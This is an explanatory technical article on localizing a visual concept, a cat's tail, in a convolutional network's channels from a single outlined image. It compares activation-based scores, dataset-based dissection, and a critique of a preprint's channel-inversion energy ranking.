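# Localizing a visual concept in neural network channels from a single annotated example

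## The task: one marked region, many channels

A convolutional neural network classifies photographs by passing them through a series of learned filters. Partway through, the network represents the image as a stack of small maps called channels, often hundreds of them. Each channel has high values at some places in the image and low values at others. The patterns a channel responds to are learned in training, not assigned in advance. To find out what a trained network has learned, researchers therefore try to match its channels to concepts, which are things people have words for, such as a wheel, a striped texture or a cat's tail.

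To localize a concept from a single annotated example, a person outlines one region in one photograph and asks which channels respond to what lies inside the outline. Most methods for connecting concepts with channels need many labelled pictures. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (Shu, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, uses one photograph of a Birman, a long-haired cat breed, with the cat's tail as the marked region.

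### What the network computes

The network receives the photograph as a grid of pixels, commonly 224 by 224, with three numbers for the colour of each pixel. The first layer slides a set of small filters over this grid. At every position, a filter multiplies the numbers beneath it by its learned weights, adds up the products, and writes the result into a new grid, usually after a simple nonlinear step. Each filter produces one such grid, called a channel. The next layer applies its own filters to the first layer's channels, and later layers continue the process, so channels deep in the network can combine edges and colours into fur or ears. In a few layers, the filters move two or more positions at a time, which shrinks the grid. In ConvNeXt-Base, one of the networks in Shu's experiments, the last layer before the classifier has 1,024 channels of 7 by 7 cells.

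Write $h_i(u,v)$ for the activation of channel $i$, meaning its value at row $u$ and column $v$ of a grid with $H$ rows and $W$ columns. Global average pooling replaces the whole channel with its mean:

$$\bar h_i = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v} h_i(u,v)$$

A linear classifier then computes a score for each class $c$ from these means:

$$s_c = b_c + \sum_i w_i^{(c)}\,\bar h_i$$

The weight $w_i^{(c)}$ can be positive or negative, and a final step converts the scores into probabilities. Pooling discards position, so the classifier receives only 1,024 numbers, in which the tail's contribution to the answer "Birman" is already mixed with contributions from the rest of the photograph.

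### Matching a pixel mask to a coarser grid

The user draws an outline on the image's pixels, which gives a 224 by 224 binary mask $R$ that is one inside the outline and zero outside. The final channels are only 7 by 7, so each cell corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels. A tail 20 pixels wide is narrower than a cell, so any cell that covers part of it also covers some of the cat's flank or the floor.

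One remedy is to shrink the mask, for instance by recording what fraction of each block lies inside the outline. The other is to enlarge the channel. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) does this by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the pixels between cell centres with weighted averages of the nearest cells. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade, 2023) also enlarges each channel to the size of the image before comparing it with a mask. The enlarged map looks smoother, but it still contains only 49 independent numbers. Shu avoids enlarging the channel by computing backwards from it to the pixels and comparing the result with the mask at full resolution.

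The pixels that can influence a cell (its receptive field) also extend well beyond its 32-pixel block, because filters in successive layers overlap. A high value in a "tail" cell may therefore come partly from the flank beside it. This is less of a problem in earlier layers, which have finer grids, but those layers are worse places to look for a tail. When Bau and colleagues compared the layers of AlexNet, an early image classifier, they found mostly colour and texture detectors in the first two convolutional layers and more object and part detectors in the fifth.

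### What counts as an answer

The answer is either a ranking or a weighting of all the channels. A ranking orders them from most to least associated with the marked region, which gives an order for inspecting them or switching them off. A weighting assigns a number to each channel, and the weighted sum of the channels is a new map that should be high where the concept is. The list of weights is called a concept vector, and some methods obtain it by fitting the weights to the mask.

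Either way, the user computes the answer on the reference image, which has the outline, and keeps it fixed for all other images. This works because the filters don't change after training, so channel 412 is the output of the same filter on every image. Shu relies on this to apply the tail ranking to every Birman test image. Removing the top-ranked channels first lowered the network's confidence in "Birman" faster than removing channels at random.

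The channel at a given index runs the same computation on both images, but there are several reasons to expect that it won't always pick out the same thing in both.

### Why one outline leaves so much open

The first reason is that a channel may be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated concepts. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) give an example from the image classifier ResNet-50 in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*. Channel 1660, in the penultimate layer, matters for recognising both digital clocks and cauliflowers. To check that it wasn't responding to a visual feature common to both, they measured which channels of the preceding layer drove it on clock images and on cauliflower images, then compared the two profiles. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for profiles of identical shape and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.47, just under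 their cut-off of 0.5. They then split the channel in two according to these profiles. On clock images, one half closely followed the original channel while the other stayed mostly inactive, and on cauliflower images the roles reversed.

The split is better evidence than the cut-off, because the cut-off is a choice and 0.47 is close to it. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that individual units often respond to unrelated concepts, and shows one such unit in DINOv2, a more recent vision model, so the case is not limited to one older network. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* describes a neuron that activates for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

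A common explanation, known as superposition, is that a network learns more concepts than it has channels, so concepts have to share channels. Hesse and colleagues add that concepts are more likely to share a channel if they rarely appear together, such as a beak and a car mirror. A single photograph is therefore unlikely to show both concepts. For example, a channel may respond to both tails and car fronts, but a photograph of a cat on a sofa probably contains no car, so the channel will appear to respond only to tails. Drawing the mask more carefully doesn't help when nothing in the image triggers the channel's response to car fronts.

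Conversely, one concept may be spread over many channels. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) found that representing a concept usually takes several filters, and that combinations of filters characterise its meaning better than single filters do. Scoring channels one at a time can therefore rank a channel far down the list even if it is useful in combination with others.

Individual channels are a reasonable place to start, even if few of them will turn out to be *the* tail channel. Bau and colleagues tested whether single channels are more meaningful than arbitrary mixtures of channels. They took the 256 channels of AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, in a version of the network trained to recognise places, and applied a random rotation, which replaces each channel with a mixture of all 256 without losing information. The number of distinct concepts that lined up with a single channel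 fell by 80 per cent. If the original channels had been no more meaningful than arbitrary mixtures, the number should have stayed about the same.

The remaining difficulty is that the outlined region of the photograph has properties other than being a tail. A Birman has a pale body with a darker face, ears and tail. The outline around the tail also encloses dark colour, long fur, a narrow shape, a particular position in the frame, and a border with whatever the cat is sitting on. A channel tuned to any of these may score well. The rest of the image rules out some of the alternatives. For example, a channel for dark fur should also respond to the face and ears, so it will receive a lower score if activation outside the outline is penalised. But if a property occurs only inside the outline, it can't be distinguished from "tail" using this picture alone.

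Mikriukov and colleagues fit a separate concept vector to each image and note that such vectors can capture background bias. They consider this an advantage because they compare vectors from many images and can study the bias directly. They also point out that a network may split what people see as one concept, for example into nearby cars and distant cars. Similarly, the channels found from an image of a tail stretched along the floor may not be the ones that respond to a tail curled around the cat's feet.

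### What a large labelled dataset adds

Network Dissection, the older approach of Bau and colleagues, resolves many of these ambiguities with labels. Its dataset, Broden, merges five existing collections in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials and textures, mostly pixel by pixel, and adds automatically generated colour names. *Interpretable Neural Network Decoupling* (2019) gives its size as over 60,000 images and 1,197 concepts. One pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's left front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". This is the same ambiguity as in the Birman's tail, but Broden can reduce it because other images contain black things other than legs and legs of other colours.

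The scoring works as follows. The method runs every image through the network and finds, for each channel $k$, the threshold that its activations exceed at only 0.5 per cent of all positions in the dataset. It enlarges the channel's map for image $x$ to the size of the labels and keeps the pixels that reach the threshold, which gives a binary map $M_k(x)$. It then compares this map with the labelled pixels $L_c(x)$ of each concept $c$:

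$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

This is the overlap between the two sets of pixels divided by their combined area, both summed over all images that have labels of the relevant category. A channel counts as a detector for a concept if the ratio exceeds 0.04. This threshold is lenient, but Bau and colleagues report that changing it affects the number of detectors while the ranking of the networks stays stable. They also asked people to judge the labels. For the channels that raters found interpretable in AlexNet's fifth layer, raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels, compared with 91 per cent of the human-written ones. In the first layer, they accepted only 37 per cent of the automatic labels.

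With one image, the procedure fails at its first step. The top 0.5 per cent of 49 cells is a quarter of one cell, so the reference image can't be used to set a threshold for unusually high activation in a given channel. The denominator also becomes much less useful. Across Broden, a channel that responds to both tails and car fronts scores lower for tails, because every car-front pixel it responds to enlarges the combined area. On the Birman photograph, only activity elsewhere in the same picture lowers the score.

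Outlining a single region mainly saves the user labelling work and lets them choose the concept freely. Broden contains an average of 854 labelled images for each part concept, and its vocabulary is fixed. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a channel matching a concept absent from Broden will score badly, and their merging of labels drops distinctions such as "left" and "top". With an outline, a user can mark a kink in the tail or a watermark in the corner without having a name for it or a second example.

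Bau and colleagues note that one channel may detect several concepts, but in their analysis they label each channel with only its best match. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) criticises this kind of labelling because it measures fit to a predefined list and does not discover the several concepts that a neuron may encode.

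### Where, how strongly, and to what effect

"Which channels respond to the tail?" can mean three things: which channels have a large share of their activity inside the marked region, which respond strongly there, or which affect the network's output, so that removing them would change the score for "Birman".

The answers can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose the tail fills three of the 49 cells. Channel A has an activation of 0.2 in the tail cells and zero elsewhere, and its classifier weight for "Birman" is 2. Channel B has an activation of 2 in every cell and a weight of 0.5. Channel C has an activation of 3 in the tail cells, 1 in ten other cells and zero in the rest, and its weight is zero. In the table, energy is the sum of squared activations.

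| Channel | Share of energy inside the tail | Mean activation inside the tail | Fall in "Birman" score if removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100% | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| B | 6% | 2 | 1.00 |
| C | 73% | 3 | 0 |

Each channel ranks first in one column. Channel A's response is the most exclusive to the tail, but it is so weak that it barely affects the classifier's output. Channel C responds most strongly on the tail but has no effect on this class, although it might matter for another breed. Removing channel B does the most damage, but 94 per cent of its pooled value comes from cells outside the tail, so the damage is weak evidence about the tail.

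The rotation experiment on AlexNet separates the same questions in a real network. The rotation removes most of the match between single channels and concepts, even though a later layer can undo it exactly and leave every output unchanged. Bau and colleagues concluded that interpretability has to be measured separately from how well a representation discriminates between classes. With a single outline, too, a channel may fit the tail closely without influencing the prediction, or influence the prediction heavily while having little to do with the tail.

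## Ranking channels by activation inside the region

The least compute-intensive rankings need only a single forward pass. The user runs the reference image through the network and compares each channel's activations with the mask. The user can make this comparison in several reasonable ways, which can rank different channels first.

### The scores and a worked example

Let $r(u,v)$ be the fraction of cell $(u,v)$ that lies inside the outline. The mean activation of channel $i$ inside and outside the marked region is then

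$$\mu_i^{\text{in}} = \frac{\sum_{u,v} r(u,v)\,h_i(u,v)}{\sum_{u,v} r(u,v)}, \qquad \mu_i^{\text{out}} = \frac{\sum_{u,v} (1-r(u,v))\,h_i(u,v)}{\sum_{u,v} (1-r(u,v))}$$

A ranking by $\mu_i^{\text{in}}$ favours channels that respond strongly on the tail, whatever they do elsewhere. The difference of means, $d_i = \mu_i^{\text{in}} - \mu_i^{\text{out}}$, favours channels whose level rises on the tail. The share of total activation favours channels that are active on the tail and almost nowhere else:

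$$s_i = \frac{\sum_{u,v} r(u,v)\,h_i(u,v)}{\sum_{u,v} h_i(u,v)}$$

The overlap is the ratio from Bau and colleagues, computed over the cells of a single image. A cell is active if its value reaches a chosen threshold. If $M_i$ is the set of active cells in channel $i$ and $R'$ is the set of cells inside the region, the ratio is $\mathrm{IoU}_i = |M_i \cap R'| / |M_i \cup R'|$. It favours channels whose active area has the same shape as the region.

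Suppose the tail fills exactly three of the 49 cells and there are three channels. Channel A has an activation of 4 in every cell, channel B has 2 on the tail and 0.1 elsewhere, and channel C has 10 on the tail and 7 elsewhere.

| Channel | Mean inside | Share inside | Difference of means | IoU at threshold 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.06 |
| B | 2 | 0.57 | 1.9 | 1 |
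| C | 10 | 0.09 | 3 | 0.06 |

Ranking by mean activation inside the region puts A above B, although A is flat and so contains no information about where the tail is. A's share is 0.06 because any flat channel's share equals the region's fraction of the map's area, here 3/49. Ranking by either the share or the difference puts B above A.

They disagree about C. If $a$ is the fraction of the grid inside the region and no activation is negative, then

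$$\frac{s_i}{1-s_i} = \frac{a}{1-a}\cdot\frac{\mu_i^{\text{in}}}{\mu_i^{\text{out}}}$$

so the share ranks channels by the ratio of the two means, which is 20 for B and 1.4 for C. The difference ranks them by the gap, which is larger for C.

The gap is meaningful only if the channels have comparable scales, and they may not. Multiplying a final-layer channel by 10 and dividing its classifier weights by 10 leaves every class score unchanged, but it makes the channel's mean inside the region and its inside-outside difference ten times larger. The share stays the same, but it ignores strength, so a channel with 0.02 on the tail and 0.001 elsewhere ties with B. Dividing each channel by its typical level on unlabelled photographs would put the channels on a common scale without further annotation.

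*Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) uses a score equivalent to the mean inside the region. It applies sparse autoencoders to vision transformers, which split an image into square patches. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that re-expresses a model's activations as a large set of features, with only a few active at a time. The user highlights some patches in one image, and the method adds up each feature's values over those patches and keeps the features with the largest totals. Flat features like channel A should be rarer here, because the autoencoder's training penalises activity.

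A strong response in the chosen picture can still mislead. Stevens and colleagues found that one feature of the vision model CLIP responded to Brazilian imagery, such as the flag and views of Rio de Janeiro, and they looked for a counterpart in DINOv2. The feature they found did respond to the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most were of lamps.

High activation over the whole image is also a poor guide to a channel's usefulness. Shu kept 2 per cent of ConvNeXt-Base's final channels and trained a linear classifier on them for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The channels with the most activation energy gave 80.2 per cent accuracy, compared with an average of 80.7 per cent for randomly chosen channels.

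### Channels broader or narrower than the outline

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 scores of this kind, including the overlap and the difference of means. They looked for the concept that describes a given neuron, but the same formulas apply when a user outlines a concept and looks for its channel. In one test, they deleted a random half of the correct concept's labels, and in the other they added random labels until there were twice as many. A sound score should fall in both cases, and a score passed if it fell for more than 90 per cent of neurons in every version of the tests.

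Only five scores passed, including IoU and ordinary correlation. The difference of means fell for only 60 per cent of neurons when labels were removed. Recall, the thresholded form of the share of activation, is the fraction of a neuron's active inputs that show the concept. It never fell when labels were added.

Both failures can also occur on the Birman photograph. One channel might respond to the whole cat, with an activation of 2 on the tail and on twelve other cells of the cat and 0.1 elsewhere, while a weaker channel responds to the tail alone, with 1.2 on the tail and 0.1 elsewhere. The difference of means is 1.4 for the whole-cat channel and 1.1 for the tail channel, so it ranks the wrong channel first. The share (0.18 against 0.44) and the overlap at threshold 1 (0.2 against 1) both rank the tail channel first. The share fails on channels that are too narrow. A channel that is active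 in only one of the three tail cells and silent everywhere else has a perfect share of 1 but an overlap of one third, and it may respond only to the tip.

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the scores on neurons whose function they already knew, such as those in a classifier's final layer. Correlation averaged 0.88, IoU 0.81 and the difference of means 0.70, where 1 means that every correct description outscores every incorrect one. They suggest that thresholding loses information and that no single threshold suits all neurons. Correlation between a channel's map and the mask needs no threshold, but it doesn't reflect the channel's strength or baseline, so B and C would each score 1.

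These results come from whole datasets, whereas a single map has only 49 cells, and neighbouring cells tend to have similar values. The tests are a good reason not to rely on the share or the difference alone, but weaker evidence that overlap or correlation will rank channels well from one picture.

### Coarse cells and a threshold from one image

If a tail 20 pixels wide runs down the middle of three cells, it covers only 62.5 per cent of each, so even a channel that is active only in those cells has a share of 0.625. A channel that detects the strip of carpet beside the tail could have the same map and score. If the photograph shifts sideways by 16 pixels, the tail straddles two columns and covers 31 per cent of each of six cells. Counting a cell as inside only when the outline covers at least half of it would then leave no cells in the region.

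Small regions also make chance matches likely. If each channel's highest cell fell at random, about 63 of ConvNeXt-Base's 1,024 final channels would peak on a three-cell tail. A channel whose three highest cells are exactly the three tail cells is much stronger evidence, because that would happen by chance in about one channel in 18,000. Real maps are smooth, so the true odds of this coincidence are higher.

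The overlap also depends on a threshold, which can't be chosen reliably from one image. With the threshold at half of each channel's maximum, every cell of channel C counts as active and its overlap is 0.06. With the threshold at 80 per cent of the maximum, only the tail cells remain and the overlap is 1. Taking the three highest cells of every channel avoids choosing a threshold, but then even a channel with no real response gets three active cells. Unlabelled photographs also help here, since they show what counts as a high value for each channel.

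### Activity in one place, evidence in another

All of these scores assume that a channel is active at the location of whatever it responds to. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, show that this assumption can fail in a vision transformer, because any patch can draw on information from any other. One feature of a CLIP model, which they label "Despair", had its highest activation on a patch of background floor. They traced that activation back through the network to spilled pills elsewhere in the image.

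The researchers inspected 100 features in each layer by hand. Mismatches of this kind were rare before layer 9 and reached about 14 per cent at layer 22. The researchers then started from a blank image and added patches from the original image one at a time, measuring how quickly the feature's activation returned. Patches chosen by tracing the activation back restored it better than patches chosen for their high activation. The 14 per cent figure depends on the researchers' own judgement and doesn't carry over directly to convolutional networks, where activation usually depends mostly on nearby pixels.

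On a 7 by 7 grid, however, an error of one cell can spoil a score. A tail detector that peaks one cell to the side looks like a channel for something else, and a channel for the hindquarters may peak on the tail. Widening the region by one cell in every direction expands a row of three cells to 15, most of which contain no tail.

A good match in location also does not establish what the channel responds to. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), a paper on sparse autoencoders for vision models, describes two features that are active on nearly identical images and regions but represent different properties. A score based only on the activation map could not separate two such features. The paper therefore proposes changing a feature's value and reconstructing the image to see what changes.

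### Negative activations

Older networks mostly use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Many newer ones, including ConvNeXt, use GELU, a smooth variant that lets small negative values through. With negative values, a channel's share of activation inside the region can fall outside the range 0 to 1. If a channel is 2 on each of the three tail cells and −0.1 on each of the other 46, its activations add up to 1.4, and its share inside the region is 6/1.4, or about 4.3.

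Taking absolute values first brings this back to 0.57. However, absolute values make a channel at −2 on the tail indistinguishable from one at +2. Setting negative values to zero instead distinguishes the two, but removes the first channel's response entirely.

### Channels that fall silent

A channel can signal a concept by becoming less active when the concept appears. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, call this an encoded absence. Let $C$ be 1 if the concept is present in an otherwise unchanged input $x$ and 0 if it isn't. Neuron $j$ encodes the absence of the concept in that input if

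$$f_j([x, C=1]) < f_j([x, C=0])$$

Such a neuron needs a source of positive activation, such as another concept or a constant, and a negative weight from something that detects the concept. In a small demonstration, they trained a two-layer network to detect whether an image of scattered coloured pixels contained a green one. The output for "no green pixel" had a positive weight from a channel for red and blue and a negative weight from a channel for green. Standard explanation methods applied to that output highlighted only the red and blue pixels.

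They then looked for the effect in networks trained on ImageNet. For each channel in the final layer before the classifier, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each. In VGG19, an older convolutional network, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch and 0.94 with one of the patches that activated the channel least. In ResNet-50, the averages were 0.18, 0.16 and 0.03. The difference between low-activation and random patches was statistically significant for all 512 channels in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 neurons in a vision transformer.

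Hesse and colleagues selected the patches for their low activation, and their definition covers any family of patterns that lowers a neuron's value, so these counts don't mean that nearly every channel detects the absence of something people could name. The random patches do rule out the explanation that any disturbance to the picture lowers the value. For three ResNet-50 channels that they illustrate, the suppressing patches seem to come from related animals. For example, features of the Leonberger, another dog breed, suppress a channel that supports "Border Collie."

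The effect of suppression on predictions is harder to isolate, because pasting patches into an image can also add evidence for other classes. Pasting eight patches with low activation in the most important channel changed ResNet-50's prediction in 84 per cent of correctly classified images, against 8 per cent for random patches. When Hesse and colleagues prevented any neuron's activation from rising, the prediction changed in 8.2 per cent of images, against 3.5 per cent for random patches. The second comparison is a better estimate of the effect of suppression alone, but it is probably low because they chose the patches for only one channel.

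In another experiment, they trained a classifier on skin photographs in which every benign lesion came with a coloured patch. They tried to remove this shortcut by penalising the patch's contribution to the "benign" score, which gave an average accuracy of 77 per cent on new photographs without patches. Also penalising the patch's negative contribution to the "malignant" score raised accuracy to 81 per cent, the same as for a model trained without the patches. With patches on the malignant lesions instead, the second penalty raised average accuracy from 41 to 59 per cent. Looking only for channels that become active inside an outlined patch could therefore miss part of the shortcut.

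On the Birman photograph, a channel that the tail suppresses might be 0 on the three tail cells and 2 everywhere else. Its mean inside the region, its share and its overlap are all zero, as they are for a channel that is zero across the whole picture. Its difference of means is −2, so it would appear at the bottom of that ranking. A user who checks both ends of the ranking would find it, provided they read the activations before a ReLU, which maps both strong suppression and mere inactivity to zero.

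But a channel for carpet would have the same map, because the tail hides the carpet beneath it, so a gap in the map is weak evidence of suppression. Hesse and colleagues' experiment shows this in practice. They also tested patches from an earlier method by Mu and Andreas, which labels a neuron "not X" when its active area avoids X. In VGG19, those patches lowered the average activation only to 2.51, compared with 2.53 for random patches on the same channels.

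A more direct check is to paint over the tail and run the network again to see whether the channel's activation rises. The result depends on what replaces the tail. Painting in more carpet would also raise the carpet channel's activation. Plain grey would avoid that, but it might remove whatever would activate the suppressed channel.

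## Removing the scene content that all channels share

A channel inversion is an image computed backwards from one channel's activations. The Energy Concentration Ratio (ECR) ranks channels by the share of that image's energy (the sum of its squared pixel values) that lies inside the marked region. This ranking has a problem because the inversions look alike. When Shu inverted final-layer channels one at a time, each inversion showed the whole photograph, foreground and background, even if the channel was only weakly active. The inversions differed in texture, colour and how their energy was divided among the regions of the image. A channel's ECR for the tail therefore depends partly on how bright and detailed the tail is in the photograph.

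### Splitting each inversion into a shared part and a residual

Shu writes the inversion of channel $i$, flattened into one long list of pixel values, as

$$\tilde V_i = C_i B + \delta_i$$

Here $B$ is an image pattern common to all channels (the shared scene component), $C_i$ is the amount of it in channel $i$'s inversion, and $\delta_i$ is the residual. The first version of the preprint calls $B$ the shared background, although $B$ contains both the cat and what is behind it.

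To find $B$, Shu takes the inner product of every pair of inversions, multiplying them pixel by pixel and adding up the results. For 1,024 channels, this gives a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix $G$. If $\lambda_1$ is its largest eigenvalue and $q$ the corresponding eigenvector, scaled to length 1, then

$$B = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda_1}}\sum_i q_i \tilde V_i, \qquad C_i = \langle \tilde V_i, B\rangle$$

$B$ accounts for a fraction $\lambda_1/\sum_i G_{ii}$ of the inversions' total energy, at least as much as any other single pattern. $B$ has an energy of 1, and each residual is orthogonal to it (their inner product over the whole image is zero).

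Shu measured this fraction for each image and averaged the results, using ConvNeXt-Base on CUB, a set of bird photographs, and ResNet-50 on Pets, a set of cat and dog photographs. Shu then repeated the calculation on four controls: inversions with shuffled pixels, inversions with randomised spatial-frequency phases, inversions mixed across photographs, and matched random noise. The table gives the highest control value and the results after channel-centring, which subtracts the mean of all the inversions of a photograph from each of them.

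| Images and network | Leading share | Highest control | Leading share, centred | Highest control, centred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CUB, ConvNeXt-Base | 0.774 | 0.152 | 0.134 | 0.147 |
| Pets, ResNet-50 | 0.959 | 0.197 | 0.241 | 0.201 |

Before centring, the shared component is far stronger than in any control. After centring, the CUB inversions have no more common structure than the strongest control, and the Pets inversions have slightly more. Centring can only have this effect if $B$ and the mean inversion are almost the same picture. Based on the CUB figures, at least about 96 per cent of the mean inversion's energy lies along $B$.

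Shu also reports a leading share of only 20.9 per cent. According to the latest version of the preprint, this figure comes from averaging the matrices over all images before computing the leading share. The order matters because averaging preserves only the relationships between channels that recur across images. If two channels contain the shared scene with the same sign in one photograph and opposite signs in another, their inner products offset each other in the average, even though each photograph has a strong shared component.

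However, this can't explain the whole gap if all the figures describe the same inversions. For centring to reduce the CUB share from 0.774 to 0.134, the mean inversion must have at least about 74 per cent of the energy of a typical inversion. The mean gives every channel equal weight in every photograph, so averaging would preserve this common structure, and the averaged matrix would also have a leading share of roughly 0.74 or more.

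The first version presents the 20.9 per cent as a per-image figure and reports cosine similarities of 0.18 to 0.21 between inversions. These results agree, because vectors of equal length with pairwise similarities of about 0.2 have a leading share of about 0.2. The 20.9 per cent therefore probably comes from a different set of inversions or a different calculation than the per-image shares, which are the better guide because they have confidence intervals and controls.

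Two other results that Shu cites for the decomposition are weaker evidence. Subtracting the shared component raises a measure of variation between channels from 0.0001 to 1.27 per cent of the average channel energy, a factor of 12,700. But the starting value is tiny because the inversion method rescales every inversion to almost exactly the same total energy, so removing different amounts from different channels would raise it whatever $B$ looked like. The cosine similarities also spread out, from between 0.18 and 0.21 to between −0.07 and 0.67. If the starting range is right, the 0.67 can't be, because subtracting the leading direction from vectors of equal length can't leave any pair with a similarity above about 0.1.

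### How much of the shared scene comes from the inversion method

The training objective is one reason to suspect the method. Shu's inversions pass backwards through the network and through small modules called correctors, which normalise the signal at several points. Shu trains the correctors so that a weighted average of all the channel inversions reproduces the photograph. Because the weights are non-negative and sum to one, training pushes the average inversion, which is nearly the same as $B$, towards a picture of the whole scene. But the correctors can do little to create such a picture themselves, because they learn only a scale and an offset for each channel.

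To test the effect of training, Shu used 200 CUB images and 185 Pets images to compare untrained correctors, correctors with random scales and offsets, and correctors trained with an added penalty that favours concentrated inversions. Entropy measures the spread, scaled to be 0 if all the energy is in one pixel and 1 if it is spread evenly. Structural similarity (SSIM) measures how closely the combined reconstruction resembles the photograph, with 1 for identical images.

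| Correctors | Entropy, CUB | Entropy, Pets | SSIM, CUB | SSIM, Pets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained as usual | 0.894 | 0.899 | 0.378 | 0.473 |
| Untrained | 0.869 | 0.858 | 0.014 | 0.068 |
| Random | 0.870 | 0.862 | 0.015 | 0.046 |
| Weak penalty | 0.739 | 0.826 | 0.472 | 0.452 |
| Medium penalty | 0.595 | 0.532 | 0.422 | 0.317 |
| Strong penalty | 0.605 | 0.541 | 0.406 | 0.292 |

The energy is almost as widely spread without training, so training doesn't cause the spread. But the resemblance to the photograph comes mostly from training. The untrained control also doesn't separate the network's effects from the method's, because untrained correctors still normalise the signal, and the signals from all channels travel back through the same early layers.

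The weak penalty matters most for the tail ranking. On CUB, it produced more concentrated inversions and a better reconstruction, but on Pets the reconstruction was slightly worse. The network therefore doesn't determine how far a channel's inversion spreads, and two sets of correctors that reconstruct the photograph about equally well could give the same channel different ECRs. Comparing the channel rankings from both sets would show how much the choice of correctors matters, without further annotation.

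Entropy measures how widely the energy is spread, but not how much of it the channels share. Repeating the leading-share calculation with each kind of corrector would test the shared component more directly.

### How the shared part distorts the ECR

Suppose every inversion has a total energy of 1. Let $s_i = C_i^2$ be the part of channel $i$'s energy that comes from the shared component, $b$ the fraction of $B$'s energy inside the marked region $R$, and $d_i$ the fraction of the residual's energy inside it. Substituting the decomposition into the ECR gives

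$$\mathrm{ECR}_i = s_i b + (1-s_i)d_i + 2C_i\sum_{p\in R} B(p)\,\delta_i(p)$$

where $p$ runs over the pixels and colour values inside the region. In the first version, Shu argues that the shared component contributes a nearly constant amount to every channel's score, so that differences between channels mostly reflect their residuals. On that argument, explicit subtraction is unnecessary, and the supplement to the first version contains no such step in its ranking procedure. It computes the ECR from the complete inversions. The latest version drops the argument but keeps the same ratio.

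The argument holds for the first term only if $s_i$ is about the same for every channel. As an illustration with invented channels, suppose that 10 per cent of $B$'s energy lies inside the region. The shared part makes up 0.774 of channel 1's energy, and 40 per cent of the channel's residual energy is inside the region. For channel 2, the figures are 0.95 and 60 per cent. Leaving out the last term of the formula for now, the scores are

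$$\mathrm{ECR}_1 = 0.774\times 0.1 + 0.226\times 0.4 = 0.168$$

$$\mathrm{ECR}_2 = 0.95\times 0.1 + 0.05\times 0.6 = 0.125$$

Channel 1 ranks first, even though channel 2 has the more concentrated residual. Subtraction reverses the order, giving scores of 0.40 for channel 1 and 0.60 for channel 2. The shared terms, 0.077 and 0.095, are similar. Most of the distortion comes from the factor $1-s_i$, which reduces the residual's contribution much more in channel 2.

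Shu's CUB figures allow differences of this size, since they are compatible with a standard deviation of up to about 0.19 in $C_i$ around an average of about 0.87. With that spread, the shared component could make up less than half of one channel's energy and nearly all of another's.

The last term of the formula, the cross term, adds a further error. $B$ and the residual are orthogonal over the whole image, but they can still overlap inside the region if an opposite overlap outside cancels it. The cross term can be as large as $2\sqrt{s_i b(1-s_i)d_i}$ in either direction, which is 0.167 for channel 1 and 0.107 for channel 2. Channel 1's ECR could therefore be anywhere from almost 0 to 0.335 while its residual share stays at 40 per cent. Even if every channel had the same $s_i$, the cross term could change their ranking.

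The problem is worse when the shared component is stronger. For ResNet-50 on Pets, the average share is 0.959, so moving all of a channel's residual energy from outside the region to inside it would raise the ECR by only 0.041, not counting the cross term.

### Subtracting the shared part

A user who has already inverted every channel can subtract $C_iB$ from each inversion and compute the ECR of what remains, without any other photographs or labels. However, the ratio ignores the size of the residual, so it favours channels whose distinctive content is mostly on the tail, even if there is little of it. In the example above, channel 2 ranks first after subtraction, although its residual makes up only 5 per cent of its energy. Ranking by the amount of residual energy inside the region favours channels with a lot of distinctive content there, and it puts channel 1 first again, with 0.090 against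 0.030 for channel 2. A very small residual may also consist largely of errors in the inversion.

Subtraction can even rank a channel highly because the tail is missing from its inversion. Suppose an inversion is blank on the tail and identical to $B$ elsewhere, with 10 per cent of $B$'s energy on the tail as before. Its original ECR is zero. Its coefficient $C_i$ is 0.9, so subtracting $0.9B$ leaves $0.1B$ outside the tail and $-0.9B$ on it. Computing the energy squares these values, which removes the negative sign, so the residual has an energy of 0.009 outside the tail and 0.081 on it, and its ECR is 0.90.

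The cross term is negative when the residual reduces the shared scene on the tail and positive when it adds to it, so its sign distinguishes the two cases. Keeping the sign also lets the user find channels that render the tail unusually faintly, which may themselves be of interest.

Subtraction also removes part of the concept. The tail belongs to the scene, so $B$ contains the average response to it. If most channels respond similarly to the tail, subtracting $B$ removes their common response from every residual. The corrected ranking therefore finds channels that respond to the tail differently from the average channel.

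Channel-centring is simpler because it subtracts the same mean inversion from every channel and needs no eigenvector, but it leaves some of the scene in any channel with an unusually large or small $C_i$. If the mean inversion is $0.88B$, channel 1 in the example still scores 0.40 after centring, while channel 2 scores about 0.52 instead of 0.60, again ignoring the cross term. The order is the same as after subtracting $C_iB$. Shu's CUB figures suggest that the two methods will often agree, since the mean inversion lies almost entirely along $B$. An exception would be a channel that contains the scene with the opposite sign, because centring would add to the scene in its inversion, whereas subtracting $C_iB$ would remove it.

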